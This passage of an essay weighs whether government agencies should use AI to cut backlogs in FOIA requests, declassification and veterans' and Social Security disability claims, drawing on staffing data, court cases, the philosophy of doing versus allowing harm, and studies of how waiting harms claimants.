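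Robodebt did great harm without AI, so whether this tool counts as AI matters less than VA's promise about benefits. If VA keeps that promise, a flag would lead to an investigation of a company rather than a debt for a veteran, which would make the project much less dangerous than the other three. But VA also says the tool will help its field staff identify suspected fraud. If those staff decide claims, a flag could make them trust the medical evidence less, even if no rule required it.

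The project also shows how easily evidence submitted for one purpose can be used for another. Veterans submitted the old questionnaires to prove they were ill, and VA is now using them to learn what fraud looks like. A January 2025 law requires VA to digitise questionnaires from outside doctors. VA's inspector general's office, VA OIG, expects this to help its anti-fraud work. Digital copies would also make it easier for software to find evidence in a veteran's favour.

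A bill in Congress would require VA to refer suspected questionnaire fraud to investigators and audit the forms regularly, and the House version left committee on 14 May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Fraud Reduction And Uncovering Deception (FRAUD) in VA Disability Exams Act* (2025). Gurganious supports the bill because he reads it as barring VA from cutting a veteran's benefits for fraud without a criminal conviction. VA officials told Congress that the bill would duplicate work they were already doing.

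Disabled American Veterans (DAV) has asked VA how it developed and tested the tool, and how it would validate the tool before applying it to veterans' files. VA could partly answer by running the tool on old questionnaires and having staff investigate a random sample of those it flags. That would show, before the tool affects anyone's claim, how often it flags honest veterans.

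## The case that backlogs come from staffing and law, not from a lack of AI

Some people who run or study records offices say that people wait for records because agencies have too few staff and because the rules send the same page to several agencies. They think arguing over whether to use AI now or hold it back is a mistake. In their view, blaming delays on "withholding AI" misidentifies the cause and takes the blame off whoever cut the staff or wrote the rules.

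FOIA is a good place to test this, because agencies report their staffing and backlogs every year.

### Fewer staff and more requests

Federal agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal year 2025 and processed 1,635,055, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The backlog of requests past their legal deadline rose 27%, from 267,056 the previous year to a record 339,671. Agencies received about 72,000 more requests than they processed, which accounts for nearly all of the growth. The department's figure for the previous year is well above Baron and Wilczek's figure for 2024, so the two counts probably cover different things.

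Full-time FOIA staff across 15 cabinet departments and 10 other agencies fell 16% in fiscal year 2025, while backlogs rose 27%. The figures come from *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), by the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman. Twenty of the 25 departments and agencies lost staff, and the backlog grew at 19 of them. Four gained staff, and the backlog shrank at three of those. The Small Business Administration increased its FOIA staff by half and cut its backlog from 413 requests to 113. The Department of Veterans Affairs lost 36% of its FOIA staff, and its backlog more than doubled.

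Deeper cuts to FOIA staff were associated with only slightly larger increases in backlogs. The median increase was 47% among the ten agencies with the deepest cuts and 40% among the ten with the mildest. Treasury lost 39% of its FOIA staff and its backlog hardly changed, while the Defense Department lost about 1% and its backlog grew by 42%.

These figures can't separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of getting more requests, because both happened in the same year. According to the Justice Department's figures, agencies processed 9% more requests than the year before despite having 14% fewer staff, so the average number completed per worker rose from about 266 to 339. The backlog grew because new requests rose even faster, by nearly 14%.

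Keeping more staff might still have stopped the backlog from growing. At 339 requests each, about 210 more workers would have kept pace with new requests, and agencies had lost about 800. This estimate may overstate the benefit of hiring, since agencies may have reached 339 partly by closing requests too soon.

There are some signs that agencies closed requests without fully answering them. About half of all FOIA closures in 2025 were for procedural or administrative reasons, such as finding no records or receiving a duplicate. Blutstein (2026) noted in *A tale of two agencies* that requesters had withdrawn 1,508 of the 3,916 requests that the Education Department counted as processed. That is 39%, compared with under 2% across the government. Administrative appeals against FOIA decisions rose 59%, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled. The rise in appeals may reflect worse decisions,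 but AI also makes appeals easier to write.

In court filings in at least 26 cases, agencies linked the staff cuts to a weaker FOIA response, according to a Washington Post count cited in *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA*, by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. Agencies that miss deadlines have a reason to plead a shortage, but some of the shortages are extreme. The Bureau of Land Management's Arizona division had one person handling all its requests. Experts who spoke to NOTUS also blamed political pressure, and neither hiring nor software would fix that. Customs and Border Protection fired at least three FOIA employees after one of them objected to mislabelling finished documents as drafts so that the agency could withhold them.

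A shortage of staff explains less of the backlog over a longer period. From 2015 to 2024, FOIA staff grew by 37%, but requests more than doubled and the backlog grew by 160%.

### The referral loop

Declassification has a legal obstacle that FOIA mostly lacks. An old secret file often contains information from several agencies, and the National Archives, which holds the file, can't release another agency's information on its own authority. It has to ask, through a process called referral:

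1. The National Declassification Center, part of the Archives, notifies each agency that has an interest in the record.
2. The agency gets a year to review its information. If it misses the deadline, the information is automatically declassified unless the agency has properly exempted it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *How does the NDC process referrals of Federal Records?*
3. For records in presidential libraries, one agency goes first. It has up to a year to finish its own review and name the other agencies with an interest, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *How does the NDC process RAC Project referrals?* (2026) sets out. Those agencies then have to review the record too.

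The one-year deadline starts only when the agency gets formal notice, so years spent waiting for that notice don't count. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, has reported a 12-year backlog at the National Declassification Center. An agency can also meet the deadline by refusing to release its part.

AI could speed up the reading at each stage and help identify which agencies need to see a record. But Jeffery Charlston, who ran the State Department's declassification reviews, wrote in a 2023 article for the American Historical Association that other agencies' secrets had confused the department's classifier. He expected better software to make referrals more accurate. Even perfectly accurate referrals would leave the decision with the other agencies, and the CIA can insist on secrecy after State has agreed to release a document.

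Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation gives that example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026. Harper calls referrals the main bottleneck in opening historical records and wants Congress to let the Archives declassify old records in its custody, whichever agency they came from. This would break the loop directly. The risk is that an archivist may wrongly release a record because they don't recognise a detail that could still expose an intelligence source.

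Harper would also double the Archives' budget and impose a 10% "declassification tax". Each agency would add up what it spends on secrecy, including security clearances, guarded rooms and classified computer networks. It would then put 10% of that total into its own declassification programme. Agencies would first need reliable accounts, which Harper says don't exist. The government's last published count of its classification decisions is for 2017. That count included about 49 million decisions to mark new documents secret because they repeated existing secrets.

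The other proposals would reduce the number of secrets. Congress would write the classification rules instead of leaving them to presidential orders, and would have a task force define "damage to the national security", the vague phrase behind many decisions to classify. Senior officials at agencies that habitually overclassify would pay financial penalties, and staff who successfully challenged a classification could receive awards. Much of the benefit would come late, because a document left unclassified in 2027 would save the government a declassification review in about 2052.

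The National Archives requested $419.7 million in its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026), $34.6 million less than the year before, although the request includes an extra $3.1 million to modernise declassification.

Even Harper's doubled budget would leave a very long queue. The National Security Archive counted 311 million backlogged pages at the George W. Bush and Obama presidential libraries and put their capacity to declassify at 500,000 pages a year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take 622 years, or 311 if doubling the budget doubled the output. Clearing it in 20 years would require about 31 times the current output, and that would probably take changes in the law and better software as well as more reviewers.

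### More capacity, more requests

A FOIA office that answers faster may attract requests from people who had thought it pointless to ask. Transport planners call a similar effect induced demand: when a city widens a road, people who used to avoid the traffic start driving, and the road fills up again. AI also adds demand by making requests, benefit claims and appeals easier to write.

The federal FOIA figures for 2025 show how extra demand could cancel the benefit of a tool. The second and third rows are hypothetical:

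| | Received | Processed | Backlog over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1.71 million | 1.64 million | grows by about 72,000 |
| Output rises 20% | 1.71 million | 1.96 million | shrinks by about 255,000 |
| Output and arrivals both rise 20% | 2.05 million | 1.96 million | grows by about 87,000 |

With 20% more output and no increase in requests, agencies would clear the whole backlog in about 16 months. If requests also rose by 20%, the backlog would grow slightly faster than it does today. Requests rose by more than two-thirds of that percentage in 2025 alone.

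The best evidence that AI is adding to demand comes from Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). It reports that David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that AI had at least partly written 29% or more of the public records requests to the Education Department in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025. It also reports that Pennsylvania's open records office expects about 6,000 appeals in 2026, twice as many as in 2021.

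FOIA staff are less sure how much AI they are seeing. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey of 193 current and recent federal FOIA workers, conducted from January to March 2026. Some 46% said they had received AI-generated requests, and 50% didn't know. Of those who had, 58% thought AI accounted for no more than a tenth of the requests they received. They judged by signs such as stilted wording, slightly wrong legal citations and a hundred requests arriving within seconds. The true share could be higher, since people can miss well-written AI text, but some bulk requests may come from ordinary scripts, which have been able to send them for years.

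An AI-written request isn't always an extra one, since the same person might have written it without AI. AI also came too late to explain most of the growth. Federal requests rose 62% between 2022 and 2024, and if Cuillier's finding holds for other agencies, people were using AI to write hardly any of them then.

Some of the clearest extra demand comes from companies. Newsroom America reports that the startup Pursuit sends roughly 180,000 records requests a year, mainly to find sales leads, and that another company, NationGraph, claims to send 10,000 a day. At that rate NationGraph would send about 3.7 million a year, more than twice the number the federal government receives. Many of these requests go to small local offices. The clerk of Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, answers them while also handling budgets and tax disputes.

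Requests written with AI can also take more work to answer. The UK's freedom of information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI may explain the increase in requests many public bodies saw in 2025. Staff told the ICO that AI-written requests can be very long and repetitive, ask for more, and make it harder to work out what the person wants. The requests may also cite legal cases that don't exist. They can still be valid, in which case the public body has to answer them.

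None of this is a good reason for an agency to refuse AI. The public will use AI to write requests whether or not the agency uses it to answer them, and an agency without AI has to handle the extra requests some other way. In Chautauqua County, New York, the law department asked for $105,982 to pay for another paralegal, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). If a tool lets an agency answer 20% more requests and 20% more people ask, the queue stays long but more people get their records. That is much more valuable if they are veterans looking for their own files than if they are companies collecting sales leads.

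Agencies can reduce demand without turning people away. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor, has argued for publishing commonly requested information before anyone asks for it. Agencies could also charge companies more for their requests, since Kwoka estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of the cost. Indiana goes further by letting agencies refuse requests they suspect are for data scraping. Transparency advocates worry that rules like this will also block requests from journalists and immigration lawyers.

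### What hiring can't do alone

The main reply to the staffing argument is that some workloads are growing too fast for hiring to keep up. Charlston gave the figures behind the State Department's forecast of a five-fold increase, saying that reviewers were handling just over 100,000 diplomatic cables a year in 2023 and would have to handle more than 650,000 by 2030. At the same speed per person, State would need about six times as many reviewers, all cleared to read classified material. The volume of other digital records is growing too. Kootz, the State official who made the forecast, told Federal News Network that AI would let the department meet the demand "without having to grow our staff in the same way".

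That is a good reason to use software, but it doesn't show that software can replace the staff. Each year's cables cover new subjects, so reviewers first read a sample to retrain State's classifier and then check its results. If State cut too many reviewers, the classifier would have less training data and more of its mistakes would go uncaught. In this kind of work, staff and software are each more useful with the other.

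When the FOIA Advisory Committee's survey asked the people doing the work what would help with the most burdensome requests, they named better technology most often, ahead of changes to the law and more staff. Some specifically wanted AI to help with review and redaction. Respondents also said throughout the survey that they couldn't keep up without more people. The committee recommended that agencies match both staffing and technology to their workload.

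These answers count against the strongest version of the staffing argument, which holds that AI is simply a distraction. A backlog can have several causes, and an agency with too few reviewers may also have a search tool that wastes their time. But the staffing argument does extend responsibility to more officials. If an official who keeps out a useful tool owes an explanation to the people left waiting, so does one who cuts staff or leaves the referral rules unchanged.

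### AI as cover for cuts

Howard, a former member of the FOIA Advisory Committee, called it a "historic mistake" in *AI and FOIA* to gut FOIA offices and hope that generative AI makes up the difference. Howard supports using AI in these offices but wants agencies to hire more FOIA staff and pair them with technologists. Instead, the government had dismissed many of the technologists who could have helped.

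It is hard to show that anyone cut FOIA staff because they expected software to do the work. Much of the software seems to have come after the cuts. Staff numbers fell in fiscal year 2025, and *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Customs and Border Protection was still acquiring a Google tool for redacting records. The agencies also said in court filings that losing staff had slowed them down, which they would be unlikely to say if they thought software had replaced those staff.

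The Archives' budget request doesn't look like a simple swap of people for technology either. It keeps staffing flat after an earlier fall from 2,796 to 2,628, and cuts $10 million from electronic records work, including digitisation. That cut is over three times what the request adds for modernising declassification.

Agencies could still use AI as an excuse later not to refill the posts. The State Department uses AI more than most agencies, yet it lost 26% of its FOIA staff in 2025 and its FOIA backlog grew by 28%. Its best-known tool is used to read cables, not to answer requests, so this is weak evidence about the tool. But it does suggest that using AI somewhere in a department won't make up for losing a quarter of its FOIA staff.

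Staff cuts also make a tool easier to justify, because even a mediocre one may look good beside an office that has just lost half its people, as the Education Department's did. A fairer test would compare the tool with the office at its earlier size, or with the staff that the same money could hire. Federal agencies spent about $127,000 on FOIA processing for each full-time FOIA worker in 2025. If declassification reviewers cost about the same, the $3.1 million that the Archives wants for modernisation would pay for about 24 of them for a year.

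## Is failing to help as bad as causing harm?

An official who blocks a useful tool, or cuts the staff who answer requests, harms people by leaving them waiting. People who argue for adopting AI quickly treat this as about as serious as harming someone directly. But many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, a view known as the doctrine of doing and allowing. If the doctrine applies to public agencies, a wrong decision by software may need a stronger justification than a late decision by a person.

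### Two rescues

The British philosopher Philippa Foot defended the doctrine with two stories, which she calls Rescue I and Rescue II in *Killing and Letting Die*.

In Rescue I, a driver is racing to save five people from the incoming tide and hears that another person is in danger elsewhere. The driver doesn't have time to save everyone, so leaves that person to die. In Rescue II, the one person is trapped on the narrow road to the beach. He is safe unless the driver runs him over, but the five will drown if the driver stops. In both cases the choice is between one death and five, but Foot thinks the driver may carry on in Rescue I and must stop in Rescue II.

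Foot's explanation depends on how the death comes about. In Rescue II, the driver would start the sequence of events that kills the man, violating his right to be left alone. In Rescue I, the driver lets an existing sequence run, which at most violates a right to be helped. Foot argues that interfering with someone usually needs more justification than withholding help. This distinction is different from the one between moving and keeping still. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) pointed out that an actor who doesn't turn up generally spoils the performance, even though the actor has done nothing.

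In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) looked for a deeper reason to stop for the man on the road. If people could run him over whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body. It would seem "to belong to the human community" (Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Quinn also thought people can kill by letting a machine run. A passenger who could stop a train, but lets it crush someone on the track in order to reach a destination, has killed that person. Officials who let faulty software keep issuing debts because they want the money are in a similar position.

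Kagan (1989), in *The limits of morality*, attacked the doctrine, arguing that nobody can defend a coherent rule against doing harm. One difficulty is how to distinguish doing harm from failing to help. On one test, a person does harm if the victim would have been fine had that person never existed. This fits both rescues, but Kagan has a counterexample. A king's younger brother squanders his inheritance, begs the king for food and starves when the king refuses. Without the king, he would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test wrongly counts the king as having killed him. If the test is instead whether the harm would have happened had the person reacted differently, every failure to help counts as doing harm.

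Kagan also asked why the line should matter. People often say they needn't help a stranger if it would require too great a sacrifice. Eriksson (1991), reviewing the argument in Swedish, asks why, if losing a million kronor excuses someone from saving a stranger's life, it doesn't also excuse murdering a stranger to get a million. Almost nobody accepts the murder, so the size of the sacrifice can't be the whole explanation. For the two rescues, Kagan's argument implies that the way the man dies can't by itself forbid driving over him. In *Précis of The limits of morality*, Kagan (1991) also rejects limits on the sacrifices people must make for others, which makes morality much more demanding.

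Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn shows why people need some special rights over their bodies, but not why these should be rights against being harmed. They could equally be special rights over the upper half of the body. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) tries to fill this gap in Quinn's defence by arguing that something belongs to a person only if it is protected from two kinds of intrusion. Driving over the trapped man intrudes on his body. A duty to save everyone, whatever the sacrifice, would intrude on the driver, whose body and jeep would be at the service of anyone in need. The doctrine protects against both, though strong enough reasons can override it.

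Woollard's example in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* is close to Foot's. A mountain rescuer taking two patients to hospital is allowed to drive past a trapped man who is about to be crushed by a boulder, but is not allowed to clear the road by pushing the boulder at him.

### Wrongful denials and late decisions

Under Foot's test, a wrongful denial and a delay are both harm allowed, though people debating AI tend to treat the denial as harm done. A veteran whom software wrongly refuses goes without a pension, and so does a veteran stuck in the queue. In both cases the agency has failed to help but has not started a new threat. The doctrine therefore gives little reason to count a wrongful denial as worse than an equally long delay, although a denial may last longer and an insulting letter can do harm of its own.

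When Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS collected debts, they took money that people already had, which is a clear case of causing harm rather than failing to help. Publishing an informant's name can also start a chain of events that ends in the informant's death. The doctrine that causing harm is worse than failing to help therefore supports stricter rules for tools that accuse people, collect money or publish secrets than for tools that grant claims or find evidence.

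Stopping a pension that someone already receives is harder to classify. The philosopher Jeff McMahan treats people who withdraw their own help as merely allowing harm if the help still depended on them. Woollard thinks it also matters who owns what is withdrawn. If you empty a bank account whose interest supports a village, you do harm if the money belongs to the villagers, but only allow harm if it is yours. A pension that the law has awarded arguably belongs to the veteran, so wrongly stopping it would do harm. Delaying for years a payment that a veteran is legally owed might do harm in the same sense.

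### Omission bias

Psychologists offer omission bias as another explanation for why people think harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. It is a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over an equal or smaller harm from acting.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested whether people treat failing to prevent harm as being as bad as causing it in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. People then gave the highest number of vaccine deaths per 10,000 at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted any number below ten. Most people gave answers well below nine, and the average among this reluctant group was about five. Ritov and Baron found similar reluctance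 when people imagined setting policy for many children.

Later researchers have disagreed about how strong the effect is. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) questioned whether the vaccination answers showed a bias at all. In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples, Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This is a moderate effect, but the plausible range was 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was weaker when people made decisions than when they judged morality or blame, and there were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

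None of this refutes the doctrine, partly because the vaccine question is unlike Rescue II. The same child faces both risks, so nobody is sacrificed for anyone else, and Quinn's worry about who has a say over a person's body hardly arises. If a vaccine kills six children and the flu it prevents kills ten, parents who refuse the vaccine give their own child worse odds. They may be applying a sensible rule to a case it doesn't fit.

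A second set of experiments, by Kahneman and Tversky, seems more threatening to the doctrine. They asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the plans by lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same plans by deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. Some philosophers conclude that the doctrine rests on the same confusion between a loss and a missed gain. Frances Kamm replied with a case in which everyone stands to lose. In it, a driver taking five healthy people to get protection from deadly snakes still may not run over one healthy person who is blocking the road.

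Experiments can show what influences people's judgments, including whether someone acted (May 2014), but not which judgments are correct. Calling a preference a bias assumes that only the outcome should count, and that assumption needs an argument like Kagan's. But the experiments do weaken any defence of the doctrine of doing and allowing that relies only on how the cases feel. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* accepts that such feelings are only the start of a defence.

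An AI tool can resemble either the vaccine or Rescue II, depending on who bears its errors. Take the invented tool described earlier, which saves 20 days on every claim but adds one wrongful denial per hundred, each of which delays the claimant by about 1,100 days. If everyone runs the same 1% risk, each claimant can expect to save 20 days and lose 11, so the tool is like a vaccine worth taking. But suppose all the extra denials fall on one-tenth of claimants, perhaps those whose old records are on paper. Each of them then runs a 10% risk and can expect to save 20 days but lose 110. The totals are the same, but a minority now waits longer on average so that everyone else can wait less. On Foot's account, the agency is still failing to help them, which is less serious than running them over, but they have a complaint that the vaccinated child doesn't.

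### Whether a government can plead omission

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that governments can't use the doctrine as an excuse. They took a deliberately hard case:

1. Suppose that executions deter murder. One study they relied on estimated that each execution prevents 18 murders.
2. A private person can say, "I killed nobody." A government can't hide behind inaction in this way, because it is always choosing among policies for controlling what other people do.
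3. A government that refuses to execute murderers has therefore chosen a policy under which more innocent people die.
4. If it takes life seriously, it may be obliged to execute.

In the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review*, John Donohue and Justin Wolfers disputed the evidence for step 1. Step 2 doesn't depend on that evidence, and it applies easily to backlogs, because an agency that keeps reading files by hand has chosen a policy with predictable waits.

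Carol Steiker, another law professor, replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005). Steiker accepted that governments have special duties but denied that this makes failing to deter a murder equivalent to carrying out an execution. An execution is a deliberate killing, and an unjustified execution is also an unjust punishment. Steiker added that the argument for required executions would commit a government to other brutal punishments if they deterred enough crime.

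This reply's point about purpose does little to support keeping AI out of claims work, since an agency that installs a claims tool doesn't aim to refuse people who qualify. Its point about punishment is stronger when a tool looks for fraud, because faster processing elsewhere wouldn't make Michigan's penalties on innocent people just.

Step 2 also proves less than it seems to, because people can be answerable for both doing and allowing harm and still need a better reason for one than for the other. The driver in Rescue I also makes a choice and has to answer for it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem like "I had nothing to do with it". A government is also made up of people with different powers. Congress may have chosen VA's budget, but the manager of a claims office did not.

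Woollard's defence is about what belongs to persons, but it offers a better reason to treat institutions differently. A private driver may refuse some rescues because their body and jeep are their own. An agency has no life of its own to protect, and it holds its computers and budget for the public, so requiring it to use them for claimants takes nothing away from it. Individual taxpayers and staff can still object to higher taxes or endless overtime. The doctrine therefore partly excuses voters who decline to pay for a bigger agency, but it gives much less excuse to an agency that doesn't use a working tool it has already bought.

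### Delay as a broken duty

A more direct argument doesn't require rejecting the doctrine. A benefits agency owes its claimants a decision, whereas a passer-by usually owes a stranger only kindness.

Foot accepted that such duties matter. James Rachels had tried to refute the doctrine with a story about two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his already drowning and watches him die. Most people think Jones is just as bad. Foot agreed, but she attributed this to the special duty adults have to care for children, which Jones broke. In the same way, parents who let their child starve can be guilty of murder. Veterans whom VA leaves waiting are in a similar but less serious position to the child's, since they can't get the benefit anywhere else and the law makes VA responsible for deciding whether they get it.

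Foot also argued that even the strictest duty to help weighs less than a duty not to injure. Parents, for example, may not commit murder to feed their starving children. An agency's duty to decide promptly therefore makes delay wrong, but it wouldn't justify making some people pay debts they don't owe so that others can be paid sooner.

US law treats some delays as breaches of duty, but duties to act mostly come from statutes rather than the Constitution. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally doesn't oblige a state to protect people from private violence, even when officials know about the danger.

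FOIA sets one of the clearest deadlines: an agency has 20 working days to decide what it will release and withhold, though the documents can follow later. The agency can take up to ten more working days in unusual circumstances, but if it misses the deadline, the requester can sue without first appealing to the agency. A court can also give the agency more time in exceptional circumstances. Since 1996, a predictable backlog hasn't counted as exceptional unless the agency shows reasonable progress in reducing it. That rule puts some pressure on agencies to find better methods, but doesn't require any particular one.

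Most other decisions fall under a looser rule in the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to finish their business within a reasonable time and lets courts compel action that agencies have "unreasonably delayed". VA's 125-day limit is its own target, so missing it breaks no law. A veteran who has waited too long can petition the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. Since *Martin v. O'Rourke* (2018), it has weighed factors that an earlier court drew up for telecommunications cases. These include whether Congress set a timetable, whether people's health and welfare are at stake, and how speeding up one case would affect the agency's other work.

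The last factor often defeats these lawsuits. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had missed a 180-day legal deadline for deciding on generic drugs. The court still refused to order a faster decision, because moving one company up the queue would only push others back. Judges in these cases largely take the agency's capacity as fixed, although a tool or more staff would change it. Two veterans' groups tried to challenge the VA's delays as a whole, but in 2012 a federal appeals court held that it had no power to hear the challenge.

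### A duty to decide and a duty to use AI

An agency can have a duty to decide promptly without having a duty to use a particular piece of software. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a case about managing public land, that courts can compel an agency to take a specific action the law requires but generally can't tell it how to do so. A court might therefore order an agency to decide a veteran's claim, but not to buy a language model.

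The moral duty works much the same way. An agency could meet it by hiring, by simplifying its rules or by using AI. It has a duty to use an AI tool only if the tool works and the agency has no other acceptable way to decide on time. An agency short of money may reach that point sooner than a rich one, which is uncomfortable because Congress could then create a duty to automate by cutting the agency's budget.

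In a reply printed with Foot's 1967 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considered a doctor with a scarce drug that could save either one patient or five others. She thought the doctor wronged nobody by giving it to the one, since no patient could say the drug was owed to them in particular. But if the doctor left the drug unused, all six could complain, because it was "ready to supply human need".

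People waiting on an agency that leaves an available tool unused have a similar complaint. But the doctor knows the drug works, while an agency seldom knows that about an office tool. When it doesn't know, claimants have a weaker complaint about the unused tool, but still a fair one if the agency is already late with their decisions and won't test it.

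## How much harm waiting does

How serious that complaint is depends on how much the wait harms people. Some of the harm from slow benefit claims can be measured, and there are good figures from the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits to Americans too ill or injured to support themselves by working.

### Deaths and bankruptcies during appeals

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020) matched SSA's appeal records against death records and bankruptcy filings. Applicants filed about 9 million appeals in fiscal years 2008 to 2019, and 109,725 people, about 1.2%, died before getting a final decision. From 2014 to 2019, about 48,000 people, or 1.3% of those appealing, filed for bankruptcy while they waited.

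GAO did not claim that the waiting caused either. SSA doesn't record causes of death, and people apply for disability benefits because they are ill. SSA's actuaries found that people waiting for a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of other adults of similar age and sex. But applicants SSA approved early died at nearly four times the rate of those waiting, because SSA identifies many of the sickest at the start. Comparing the two groups without accounting for how sick they were would therefore make waiting look protective.

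The count of 48,000 bankruptcies is just as hard to interpret. In the same six years, about 45,000 applicants went bankrupt before they applied, and about 90,000 did so after their final decision. Illness can clearly ruin people's finances without a long wait for a decision. But some of the 90,000 may have run up their debts while waiting, so waiting could also have contributed to more than 48,000 bankruptcies.

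A larger share of applicants died waiting when the queue was slower. Among applicants who claimed in 2011 and appealed, the median wait was 572 days and 1.04% died before a decision. For 2015 claims, the median was 839 days and 1.57% died. The wait grew by 47% and the share who died by 51%, which is about what we would expect if waiting didn't affect health and people simply had more time in which to die. The annual death rate among people with pending appeals also rose, from 0.52% in 2011 to 0.72% in 2018. This could be because waiting made people sicker, but applicants may also have been getting older, and GAO did not adjust for age.

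Delay harms people who die in the queue even if it doesn't shorten their lives, because they never get the money. About 49% of finished appeals succeeded. If the people who died would have won equally often, about 54,000 of them were entitled to benefits. At the death rate for 2011 claims, cutting 40 days from every appeal would mean about 7 fewer deaths without an answer per 10,000 appellants.

SSA had already refused everyone in GAO's count at least once. Some of those refusals were right at the time, since people can get sicker or send new evidence later. But if SSA used a tool to process files faster and refused more people as a result, the queue in which these people died would get longer.

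### Fast and slow examiners

To measure the effect of delay itself, researchers need to compare people whose waits differed for reasons unrelated to their health. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) does this using Social Security claims. The state offices that make the first decision on each claim sort cases somewhat by type of illness and give priority to terminal ones, but otherwise assign them to examiners more or less at random. Examiners take about three months on average, and slow ones (at the 90th percentile) average 1.9 months longer than fast ones (at the 10th). Similar people can therefore wait for different lengths of time depending on which examiner they get.

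The study covered just over a million people who got a first decision in 2005. The researchers predicted each applicant's wait from how long the same examiner took with everyone else's cases. They left out the applicant's own case because a complicated illness could both slow the claim and keep the person out of work. They then looked up everyone's later earnings in tax records. Slow examiners were no stricter than fast ones, so differences in later earnings probably came from the wait.

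Three years after the first decision, each extra month of waiting had reduced the share of applicants in work by 0.47 percentage points and average annual earnings by $133. The study counted anyone earning more than $1,000 a year as working, and only 24% of applicants did. The average wait, including appeals, was 14.1 months, which would imply a loss of nearly 7 percentage points in employment and $1,875 in annual earnings if every month of waiting does equal harm.

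The likely explanation is that applicants stay out of work to protect their claims, since SSA would refuse anyone earning more than about $1,000 a month. In the meantime, their skills may fade, employers may distrust the gap in their work history, or they may lose the desire to work. Autor and colleagues favour the loss of skills as the explanation, but their data can't separate the three.

The researchers tested their reasoning using a legal rule that benefits can't start until five months after a disability begins. Applicants have to stay out of substantial work during those months however fast the examiner is, so if delay does its damage by keeping people out of work, a slow examiner should do no harm until the five months are over. They found no significant effect from delay during that period, but each month of delay after it reduced employment two years later by 0.53 points. This makes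 it hard to argue that slow examiners were harming people in some other way.

Among people approved at the first attempt, the harm persisted six years after the decision. Across all applicants, it had roughly halved by then, and the effect on employment was no longer statistically significant. For people SSA finally refused, the estimates were smaller and too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The 2008 recession fell in the middle of the study period. The researchers left out about 108,000 people who died within two years of their first decision, so the results can't show whether waiting causes deaths.

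Autor and colleagues suggest that changing the process so applicants can work while they wait may help more. That would require changing the rules but wouldn't require any software.

A strict examiner also lengthened the wait far more than a slow one did. Getting the strictest examiner in an office instead of the most lenient added nearly seven months on average, because refused applicants appealed and spent more than 15 further months doing so. If each wrongful denial adds 15 months, between four and five extra denials would cancel the saving from the hypothetical tool that saves 2,000 days over a hundred cases. Fewer than two would cancel it if each added three years, as Cordle's did.

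### Current waits, and how far the findings apply to veterans

A first decision on a Social Security disability claim took 195 days on average between October 2025 and April 2026, and a hearing took 266, according to figures the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Collins. A review called reconsideration comes between those two stages, and it averaged 241 days in fiscal year 2025, according to the agency's *Workload and Outcome Measures*. Someone who goes through all three therefore waits about 700 days, not counting the time they take to file each appeal.

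These waits have shortened. In fiscal year 2026, first decisions came 40 days sooner than in 2024, and hearings 72 days sooner, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). If the 2005 results still hold, a 40-day shorter wait would leave about 6 more applicants per 1,000 in work three years later. SSA credits its "digital-first strategy" for the improvement, but comparing two years can't separate the effect of new technology from the effects of other changes. The number of first claims pending has stopped falling, and was 911,000 at the latest count, slightly more than the 885,000 SSA reported for 2025.

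VA decides the average disability claim in under 80 days, so most veterans wait much less than this. VA also pays most disability compensation whether or not the veteran works, which removes the main reason Social Security applicants don't work. Many veterans with a pending claim already get some benefits, as Cordle did. For a typical VA claim, the Social Security results therefore probably overstate the harm of a day's wait. They may be more accurate for veterans who spend years on appeals, or who are seeking the higher rate that VA pays to those who can't hold a steady job.

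### What back pay repairs

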